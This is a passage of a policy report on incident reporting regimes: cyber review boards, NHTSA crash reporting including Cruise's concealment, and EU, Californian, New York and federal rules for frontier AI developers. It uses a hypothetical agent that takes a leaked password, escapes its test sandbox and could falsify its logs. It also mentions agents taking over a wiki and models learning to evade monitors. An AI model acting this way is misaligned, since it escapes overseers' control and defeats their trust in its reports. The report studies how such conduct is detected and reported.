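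Some members of the Cyber Safety Review Board worked for companies that compete with those it might investigate. According to the Potomac Officers Club's *DHS, CISA Name New Cyber Safety Review Board Members*, the members who left in 2024 included people from Palo Alto Networks and Verizon, and a new member came from SentinelOne. Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne sell security products that compete with Microsoft's. Herr (2024), a researcher at the Atlantic Council think tank, told a Senate committee that the board needed to be free of conflicts of interest in both industry and government.

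This objection does little to weaken the finding about the snapshot, which Microsoft confirmed. It does more to weaken the comparison with other cloud providers, because the board learned about those providers' safeguards largely from the providers themselves. The board recommended that CISA check every year which safeguards the major providers actually use and publish the results, which would help answer the objection.

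The choice of cases was another weakness. Lawfare pointed out that the executive order creating the board gave it little guidance on which incidents to review. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) called for public criteria and described the board's decision not to review the SolarWinds hack as controversial. In that hack, Russian spies got into several federal agencies through a software update. Unlike the independent investigators who handle air accidents, the board reported to a government department, which may have made it awkward to examine the government's own failures.

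On 20 January 2025 the Trump administration removed the members of all Department of Homeland Security advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The board was then investigating Chinese-linked intrusions into at least nine telecommunications companies. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) quoted a dismissed member as saying that the board had taken a few years to work out how to run an investigation. A former member expected that any successors would have to start the telecommunications review from scratch.

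In May 2025, four senators asked the department to re-establish the board (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). Nothing appears to have replaced it. If Congress had created the board by statute, as it did the NTSB, halting a cyber investigation in this way would have been much harder.

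## Driverless cars: crash reports from competing developers

American regulators already require competing developers of one kind of AI system to report its failures. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered 108 companies to report certain crashes of vehicles that drive themselves or assist the driver, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. Before that, the agency had few timely sources of crash notices, and those sources varied by company.

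NHTSA issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) under an existing power to demand reports from any person, so it did not need a new law and could act quickly. It has amended the order three times since.

### Which crashes count

The order covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system, such as the software in a robotaxi, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, sets these deadlines:

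| Deadline | Automated driving | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death; someone taken to hospital; a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck; an air bag deployed; a vehicle towed away | The same, except for towing |
| The 15th of the next month | Other crashes with more than $1,000 of property damage, or with less if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |
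| The 15th of the month after new information arrives | An update to any five-day report | The same |

The duty to report applies if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash, or if someone had tried to switch it on. A company must therefore report a crash even if the software handed control back to the driver at the last moment. It must also report crashes it knows of only from allegations, such as those in a lawsuit or a news story.

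But the order does not require operators to report near misses, such as a robotaxi running a red light and just missing a cyclist. NHTSA can investigate such an event, but it has to learn of it some other way.

The 2023 amendment included changes that the industry had sought, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). It also added fields to the form, including separate hardware and software versions and any state permit. The 2025 amendment eased the reporting burden further. Until then, companies had one day to report the specified crashes and had to file an update on the tenth day, even if they had learned nothing new. NHTSA also dropped the monthly reports that companies had to file when nothing had happened, and most duplicate reports of the same crash.

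Most of these cuts seem harmless, but the slower first notice is a real drawback for robotaxis. Cars in a fleet often run the same software, so a fault that causes one crash may still be present in hundreds of other cars the next day.

As of mid-2026, the 2025 version was the latest. It runs for three years from April 2025. In a May 2026 notice, *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, NHTSA sought approval to collect the reports for another three years. NHTSA had announced before the 2025 amendment that it would propose a permanent rule, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

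### A description without a cause

The order requires a description of the crash. It does not require a root cause or a corrective action.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, a guide to the 2023 form, lists fields for the car's speed, what it was doing before the crash, which parts of it made contact, the worst alleged injury, and whether video or other data exist. Another field records whether the company is investigating, but not what it has found. The most informative field is the narrative, where the company can describe events before, during and after the crash in up to 4,000 characters.

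NHTSA requires a company to update its crash report when it learns something new, but a developer can comply fully without ever investigating the crash. A European bank, by contrast, must give the root causes of a major computer failure in its final report.

NHTSA treats the reports as leads. Its staff choose which crashes to follow up and can then inspect the vehicle, demand data from the company or seek a recall. In a recall, the company must describe the defect and the remedy. This approach is sensible for an agency with enough investigators, but when NHTSA does not follow up a crash, other developers may never learn its cause.

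### What companies may withhold

NHTSA publishes the reports every month in files that anyone can download, including rival companies and journalists. The reports name the company, unlike the airlines' pooled data or the EU's summaries of bank failures.

Companies may claim that three fields contain confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. NHTSA reasons that police forces and public crash databases already make the kind of information in the other fields available. It also states in the order that it gives no assurance of confidentiality for those fields. That matters because the Supreme Court held in 2019 that business information can be exempt from release when the government has promised to keep it private.

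To withhold part of a narrative, a company must bracket the specific words and send NHTSA a supporting letter. The agency then hides those words until its chief counsel rules on the claim, so a redaction in the public file does not mean the agency has accepted the claim.

Consumer Reports (2026), the product-testing and advocacy group, supports the order but objects to this treatment of narratives, because narratives help researchers and the public understand how a crash happened. It accepts that some technical details may deserve protection. A reasonable rule would let companies withhold how their software works but not how the car moved, since any bystander could have filmed that.

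### Why the counts cannot rank companies

People may be tempted to use the named reports to compare companies, but NHTSA warns against this. Its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, explains that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. Some companies also hear about more of their crashes than others do, because some cars send data to the manufacturer at once, while other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if the owner complains.

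Suppose two companies sell driver-assistance systems:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 100 million | 20 million |
| Reportable crashes that happened | 100 | 40 |
| Share the company learns of | 90% | 25% |
| Crashes reported | 90 | 10 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 1 | 2 |

Company B's system crashes twice as often per mile as Company A's, but B reports fewer crashes and still looks safer after an analyst divides by mileage. Even if both companies detected every crash, the comparison would be unfair if A's customers drove mostly on motorways and B's in cities.

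Mileage would help much more with robotaxis, because their operators usually have detailed data on every crash. Collecting mileage is also feasible. When NHTSA settled with the robotaxi company Cruise in 2024, it made Cruise report its fleet size and miles travelled every 90 days, broken down by zip code. The agency could ask every robotaxi operator for the same figures, not just a company that had broken the rules.

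### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:30 that evening, a human driver hit a pedestrian at a crossing in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

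Cruise said that Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired, later found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. As a result, the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the car did not detect that it was already in the outermost lane. Other developers could use this finding to check what their own cars do after hitting someone. But the order did not require Cruise to produce it, and Cruise published a redacted version only after the crash had become a scandal.

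By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Some of them briefed NHTSA, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the San Francisco mayor's office that day. They planned to play the full video without commentary, but connection problems probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. This account comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct. The DMV's account is harsher. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage the department saw ended when the car first stopped.

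Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA that afternoon and its ten-day report on 11 October, although NHTSA's form explicitly requires post-crash details. Yet Cruise had given NHTSA the full video on 3 October, before it filed the first report. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise did not describe the dragging in a report until 3 November.

California's DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked for the longer video and received it on 13 October. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services, had heard on 3 October only that the car stopped on impact. It learned that there was more footage at a meeting with the DMV on 11 October and obtained the video eight days later, according to its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023).

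A compulsory root-cause statement might have exposed the omission, because Cruise could hardly have explained the side-impact error without mentioning what the car did next. But Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting early media reports that blamed their car for the first collision. They could have named the hit-and-run driver as the cause, which was true of that collision, and still left out the car's later behavior, which other developers needed to know about.

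### What the omission cost

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 because it judged the cars unsafe and because Cruise had withheld safety information. Cruise then halted operations nationwide and in November recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Fortune (2024).

The fines came later and were small. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the utilities commission imposed its maximum fine of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to submit a plan for improving its reports. It had found and corrected four earlier reports that lacked necessary details about its software's role or performance.

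NHTSA can now fine a company up to $27,874 per violation per day. At that rate, leaving one incomplete report uncorrected for 31 days and another for 23 would cost about $1.5 million, almost exactly what Cruise paid. A company that conceals facts about one crash for a month would therefore face a fine far below the legal maximum of $139 million for a related series of violations.

In November 2024 Cruise also resolved a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation. It paid $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Quinn Emanuel had found that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive, but that finding was mainly about the spoken briefings. The charge was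 about the written report, for which Cruise accepted responsibility. Cruise's admission deserves more weight than the opinion of a firm it was paying.

Losing its permits probably hurt Cruise far more than the fines, which totaled about $2.1 million. Its chief executive left, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition.

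### Whether reports have changed other cars

NHTSA's page on the order explains how staff use the reports but gives no count of the investigations or recalls that have followed. In one case, the agency opened an investigation in October 2024 covering about 2.4 million Teslas, after four reports under the order described crashes in poor visibility, such as sun glare or fog, while the company's Full Self-Driving system was on. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Four reports are too few to estimate a crash rate, but they helped investigators identify a specific problem to examine.

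Cases in which one developer's report led to a change in a competitor's vehicles are harder to find. The Tesla investigation and the Cruise recall each covered only that company's cars. Competitors can read each other's crash narratives, but nobody has to analyse them for the whole industry, as INPO does for nuclear plants. Developers also don't have to respond when a rival's crash suggests a weakness in their own software.

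Late and missing reports also weaken the system. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla reports that had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Consumer Reports had already criticised the 2025 amendment for doing little about underreporting.

### The industry's objections

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most large carmakers, argues that NHTSA underestimates the work of crash reporting. The agency expects 3,704 driver-assistance reports a year, but carmakers must check every crash they hear about to see whether it qualifies. Under a separate rule, they sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 injury, death and property-damage claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022. Level 2 steering assistance was available in roughly half of new vehicles by the 2025 model year, so carmakers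 will have more crashes to check.

NHTSA responds that it has already cut the paperwork and that most companies now have more than five years' experience and established procedures. The carmakers dispute the second point. They do face a real burden, but 18,000 claims a year is about 50 a day across an industry that sells some 16 million vehicles annually, which sounds manageable.

The Alliance also complains that NHTSA does not adjust the data for the number of vehicles or miles driven. This is true, but it is a better reason to collect mileage than to collect fewer crash reports. The Alliance wants to end Level 2 reporting, arguing that NHTSA would still get complaints from owners and reports under other rules. Tesla's Full Self-Driving system is Level 2, so this change would have removed the four reports behind the 2024 investigation.

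Another proposal would shorten the 30-second window to five seconds, as in international rules for driver assistance. At 60 mph, a car travels half a mile in 30 seconds and 440 feet in five. The shorter window would exclude some crashes that had nothing to do with the software, but also some in which the software handed over control as a problem developed and left the driver too little time to respond.

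The carmakers would accept national data collection if it barred states and cities from requiring their own reports. A single system would be cheaper to comply with. But two California agencies discovered what Cruise had left out by comparing information with other officials, and Congress should be wary of removing that check.

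## The reporting rules for frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, like robotaxi companies, answer to several authorities. The European Union and California already require them to report certain serious failures. New York's requirement takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has also enacted one, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank study. The US federal government has only voluntary guidance and proposed bills. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported in September 2026 that public companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, but that no federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour before it causes concrete harm.

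Suppose a developer is testing an agent on a programming task. The agent finds a password that an engineer left in a file, uses it to get out of its test environment, and runs on a supplier's server over the weekend. It does this without being told to, and nobody is hurt. Whether the developer must report the incident depends almost entirely on which rule applies.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

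The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires these companies to track and document serious incidents. They must also report the incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*).

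Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The agent's activity on the supplier's server over the weekend probably doesn't meet this definition.

Article 55 sets no deadline in days and does not require companies to report a root cause. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, adds both requirements. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI signed while Meta declined. A company that has not signed must show in another way that it complies with Article 55.

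Under Commitment 9 of the Code, the deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. According to a summary of the Code by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, the required contents are the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective actions and a root-cause analysis. The developer must keep the records for at least five years.

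The root-cause analysis must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safety measures that failed. It need not be in the first report, and the Commission's reporting template likewise leaves the definitive root causes to the final report. A developer that lacks some of the information must record that under the Code, which is better than the EU's form for banks, which has no "unknown" option.

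Suppose a developer learns on 1 March 2027 that its model was involved in a death. Its first report is due by 11 March. If it sends the report that day, an update is due by 8 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June, more than three months after it learned of the death. This is slower than the month or so a bank gets, but AI failures may be harder to explain than an expired certificate, and the updates should keep the developer reporting in the meantime. The developer has some influence over when an incident counts as resolved, so the AI Office should check that date.

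The five-day category might cover the escaped agent, since breaking into a supplier's server resembles a cyberattack. But cybersecurity breaches are not on the Act's own list of serious harms, so a developer could argue that it did not have to report the incident.

Near misses do not appear in the AI Act, as Hennis points out, but the Code requires signatories to consider them when identifying risks. Signatories must also reassess their safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. They therefore have to keep track of near misses, but do not have to send the AI Office a report on each one.

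The Code also states that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This may reassure a company's lawyers, but it is much weaker than the waiver American pilots get for reporting to NASA, because it doesn't limit what the Commission can do with the information. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

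Neither Article 55 nor Commitment 9 obliges the AI Office to pass on what it learns to other developers.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. In early September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki. Hennis doubts that the event met the Act's definition of a serious incident. A Commission spokesman said such a report was "not just a tick-box" and that the company had to be precise about the measures it planned to take. The Commission did not disclose which article the company had filed the report under. It also did not disclose when it received the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay was "undue".

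By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The first question suggests that the companies' reports had not given the number of incidents.

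An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, called on the Commission to follow these requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. The signatories, who include members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also noted that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify it. The second request is probably more urgent, since the Commission can fine a company for an inaccurate report only if someone can find the inaccuracy.

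### High-risk systems report under Article 73

Articles 55 and 73 of the AI Act both concern serious incidents, but Article 55 applies to models, while Article 73 applies to finished systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider of a high-risk system must normally report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority within 15 days, or within ten days for a death and two days for the most disruptive events. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

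Few of these reports are likely soon. The EU postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also changed who receives some of the reports. Under the new Article 75(1a), if the same company or group makes both the model and the high-risk system built on it, the provider usually reports serious incidents to the AI Office, which must promptly inform the authority in the country where the provider is based. Exceptions include systems used in critical infrastructure and in regulated products. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on its own model, it would report to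 the AI Office, but a Spanish company that built a hiring tool on OpenAI's model would report to the Spanish authority. The change should make it easier for the AI Office to connect a failure in a product with a weakness in the underlying model.

The regulation gives the AI Office new powers over these systems. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates these powers from 2 August 2026. Officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. If a company obstructs them, they can charge it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day. These powers apply to AI systems, while for the models themselves the Act lets the Commission demand information, evaluate a model and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. Inspectors therefore appear to have a clearer right to enter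 an office to investigate a faulty hiring tool than to investigate an agent that escaped during testing.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if it "results in death or bodily injury".
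- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- A model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a model helped someone carry out a chemical attack that killed 30 people, the developer might not have to report it.

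Only the deception category can apply when nobody has been harmed. The agent's escape alone would not qualify. If the agent had also falsified its activity log to hide where it had been, the developer would have to decide whether this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and nobody outside the company would know that the developer had to make this decision.

The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

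SB 53 does not require incident reports to state a cause or a corrective action. A developer that learns more later "may file an amended report", but need not. The American nuclear rule is stronger, since a plant must at least state the cause if it knows it. Under SB 53, a developer could know why its model deceived its engineers, leave this out of the report, and still comply. The larger developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but they can decide whether that includes looking for root causes.

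The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. A company could therefore violate this rule by inventing a cause for an incident, but not by giving no cause.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but the penalty applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A single penalty is therefore less than 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue, and far less for the biggest developers.

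Insiders may be a stronger check than the fine. SB 53 bars a company from retaliating against employees who work on these risks if they have reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law and report this to the attorney general or a federal authority. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services is only required to review developers' reports.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymised and aggregated form. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity or public safety. Because there are so few frontier developers and the reporting threshold is so high, a summary may cover only one or two incidents, and readers could easily guess which company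 an informative account was about. The office can share full reports with the federal government and state agencies, but SB 53 does not provide for sending lessons to other developers.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after the legislature had agreed to change it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments bring the law largely into line with California's, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

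The main difference in incident reporting is that New York will give developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Reports must contain the same four elements as in California, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, so New York does not require a cause or a corrective action either. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

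A root cause identified within 72 hours is unlikely to be reliable, so it is reasonable to leave it out of the initial notification. The flaw is that the rules don't require a final report. New York could correct this more easily than California, because its amended law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power. The department already receives cybersecurity notices from banks within 72 hours and knows how to handle staged reports. Depending on how far its new power extends, it might be able to require a second report stating the cause without new legislation.

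### The federal guidance on control incidents

On 16 October 2026 three federal agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, following an executive order that changed the government's terminology.

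Under the agencies' definition, a control incident involves "significant uninstructed actions" that breach the operator's limits. These limits can be implicit, so the developer could not excuse the weekend escape by saying that nobody had forbidden the agent to use the password. A control incident can happen in development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

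A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident, although the danger of one was imminent or the developer could reasonably have foreseen that danger. If an engineer had noticed that the agent could reach the supplier's server and closed the connection before the agent used it, that would probably have been a control near miss.

The definition leaves out prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, and here the attacker did. The agencies also exclude deliberately backdoored models. They reason that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server on its own initiative.

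This distinction helps engineers because the remedies differ. An injected instruction calls for better screening of what the agent reads, while an unprompted escape may call for changes to its training or permissions. But the distinction also makes the definition hard to apply on the first day. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, the result looks the same whether or not an attacker told it to, and the developer may need weeks to review everything the agent had read. A law that used this definition to trigger reporting should require a report whenever a control incident is reasonably possible, so that developers have no reason to wait until they know the cause.

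The recommendations on evidence are the most detailed in any of these rules. According to the National Law Review, developers should preserve the model's weights and intermediate versions, its test environment, the network logs, and the actions the agent attempted but the system rejected. The logs should be tamper-resistant and detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. People should verify the key facts, and developers should cross-check them with models from a different family, presumably because a related model might share the same fault. Investigators should also look for similar agents that took part or got past the same control.

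Developers should find the root cause as well as fix the weakness the agent exploited, according to *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. For the weekend escape, changing the leaked password would not be enough. Investigators would also have to find out why the test environment could reach the supplier's server, and perhaps why the agent treated finding a password as permission to use it.

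Before restarting the agent, the developer should confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the recorded sequence of actions against them. It should also write an after-action report and document the risk it has decided to accept. Few of the hospitals described earlier tested their corrective actions this directly, but AI developers can rerun a failure cheaply and without endangering a patient.

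The agencies also warn that if an incident happened during training, the recovery itself could reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect next time. For instance, a model penalised whenever a monitor catches it might learn to avoid the monitor. Pumps and aircraft do not have this problem, so the corrective action reported for such an incident needs more scrutiny than a new maintenance schedule would.

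The last three practices concern reporting. Developers should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised and share timelines and transcripts with them. They should meet any legal duty to report to the government, including cybersecurity reports to CISA. After that, they should voluntarily tell specialist centres at NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses, focusing on what the agent did without authorisation and why. Where appropriate, they should inform the public as early as feasible (The Vanguard USA, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*) and publish measures and lessons that could help others in the industry.

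On paper, this comes closest to the full sequence from event to lesson, but a developer can ignore all of it without penalty. The National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, which would give them some force in contracts, insurance and lawsuits. It also advises companies to have lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege. That is normal legal advice, but it could keep the best account of the root cause from the people who need it. Microsoft cited privilege when the Cyber Safety Review Board asked about its inaccurate post on the stolen key.

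NIST plans to update its main incident-response guide to cover AI, and to examine what AI incident reports should contain. It also plans a community where organisations can share lessons, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### The bills in Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). His announcement, published in the Gladewater Mirror as *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, describes the main terms. The Department of Commerce would decide which models are capable enough to be covered. Developers of those models would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it and supplement the report as they learned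 more. For the most serious cases, Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs within 48 hours.

The triggers include attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, and the theft of model weights. None of these requires harm, so the bill would probably cover the escaped agent. Developers would also have to report certain capabilities, such as the ability to help attack critical infrastructure or to speed up the development of more powerful AI without human help. A capability found in testing is a warning, not a failure, so asking for its root cause would make little sense. If Congress adds a requirement to report causes, it should apply only to the incidents.

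The announcement does not mention a root cause, a penalty or any feedback to other developers. The bill had not become law by mid-September. CNA reported at that time that no federal system generally required companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they discovered it.

The FRONTIER Act is broader than California's law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's four kinds of critical safety incident, but developers would have to report two of them, unauthorised access to a model's weights and "Loss of control of such model", even if no death or injury resulted. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong forum post, takes this to mean that a developer would have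 72 hours to report any model that broke out of its test environment. The bill does not define loss of control, so this reading is plausible but not certain, and people disagree about whether a trigger should be that broad.

Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), state attorneys general could opt in to receive them and help enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. At that rate, a company that concealed an incident for 100 days could owe $100 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed independent organisation to assess how they manage risk.

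The bill lets the Under Secretary set the format of reports by regulation, so the report form could include sections for the cause, the evidence and the corrective actions even if Congress left those details out.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a package that could include the bill. He called the process "frustratingly slow". Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. For incident reports alone, exchanging the state rules for the federal ones would be reasonable, because the federal trigger and penalty are both stronger and state attorneys general could still see the reports.

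### Causes, near misses and lessons

California and New York don't require developers to report an incident's root cause. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires them to report possible corrective measures but not the cause, so only developers that have signed the Code of Practice must give the EU a root-cause analysis of a model's failure. Most of the leading American developers have signed at least the Code's safety chapter, so they must already be able to produce this analysis. California could ask for a copy, which would take them little extra work.

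No binding rule requires developers to report near misses as a category. SB 53's deception category can cover some events that did no harm, and the two federal bills would cover many more. But under the federal definition, an agent's escape counts as a control incident even if it hurts no one. An authority would learn of earlier near misses, such as an open connection that an engineer closed in time, only if the developer volunteered them.

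Sharing lessons is the weakest part of all these rules. An engineer at another company will not learn which connection to close from a yearly summary written for Californian politicians. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, but the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the agreement is used. Another bill, described in the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, would have NIST set up a voluntary reporting programme and a national database of AI flaws. These could help, but companies would still choose what to report.

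| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Contents | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Lessons feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Serious harm | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days, updates every four weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution | Corrective measures; under the Code, also the chain of events and a root-cause analysis | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No duty |
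| AI Act, Articles 73 and 75(1a), for high-risk systems | Serious harm | 2 to 15 days | Incident report, then an investigation and corrective action | National authority; AI Office if one company makes both model and system | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Between authorities only |
| California, SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; some deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Date, reasons, short description, internal use; no cause or corrective action | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
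| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Largely as in California | 72 hours | As in California | Office within the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yearly report by the office |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance (voluntary) | Control incidents and near misses | As early as feasible for public disclosure | What the agent did and why, after a search for the root cause | NIST and NSA; CISA where the law requires | None | Developers publish useful lessons, where appropriate |
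| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Evasion of oversight, stolen weights, dangerous capabilities | Seven days | First report and later supplements | Department of Commerce | None announced | None announced |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Access to weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm, some deception by a model | 72 hours | Format open to regulation | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; state attorneys general who opt in | $1 million per violation per day | Open to later rules |

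## The AI agent incidents disclosed in 2026

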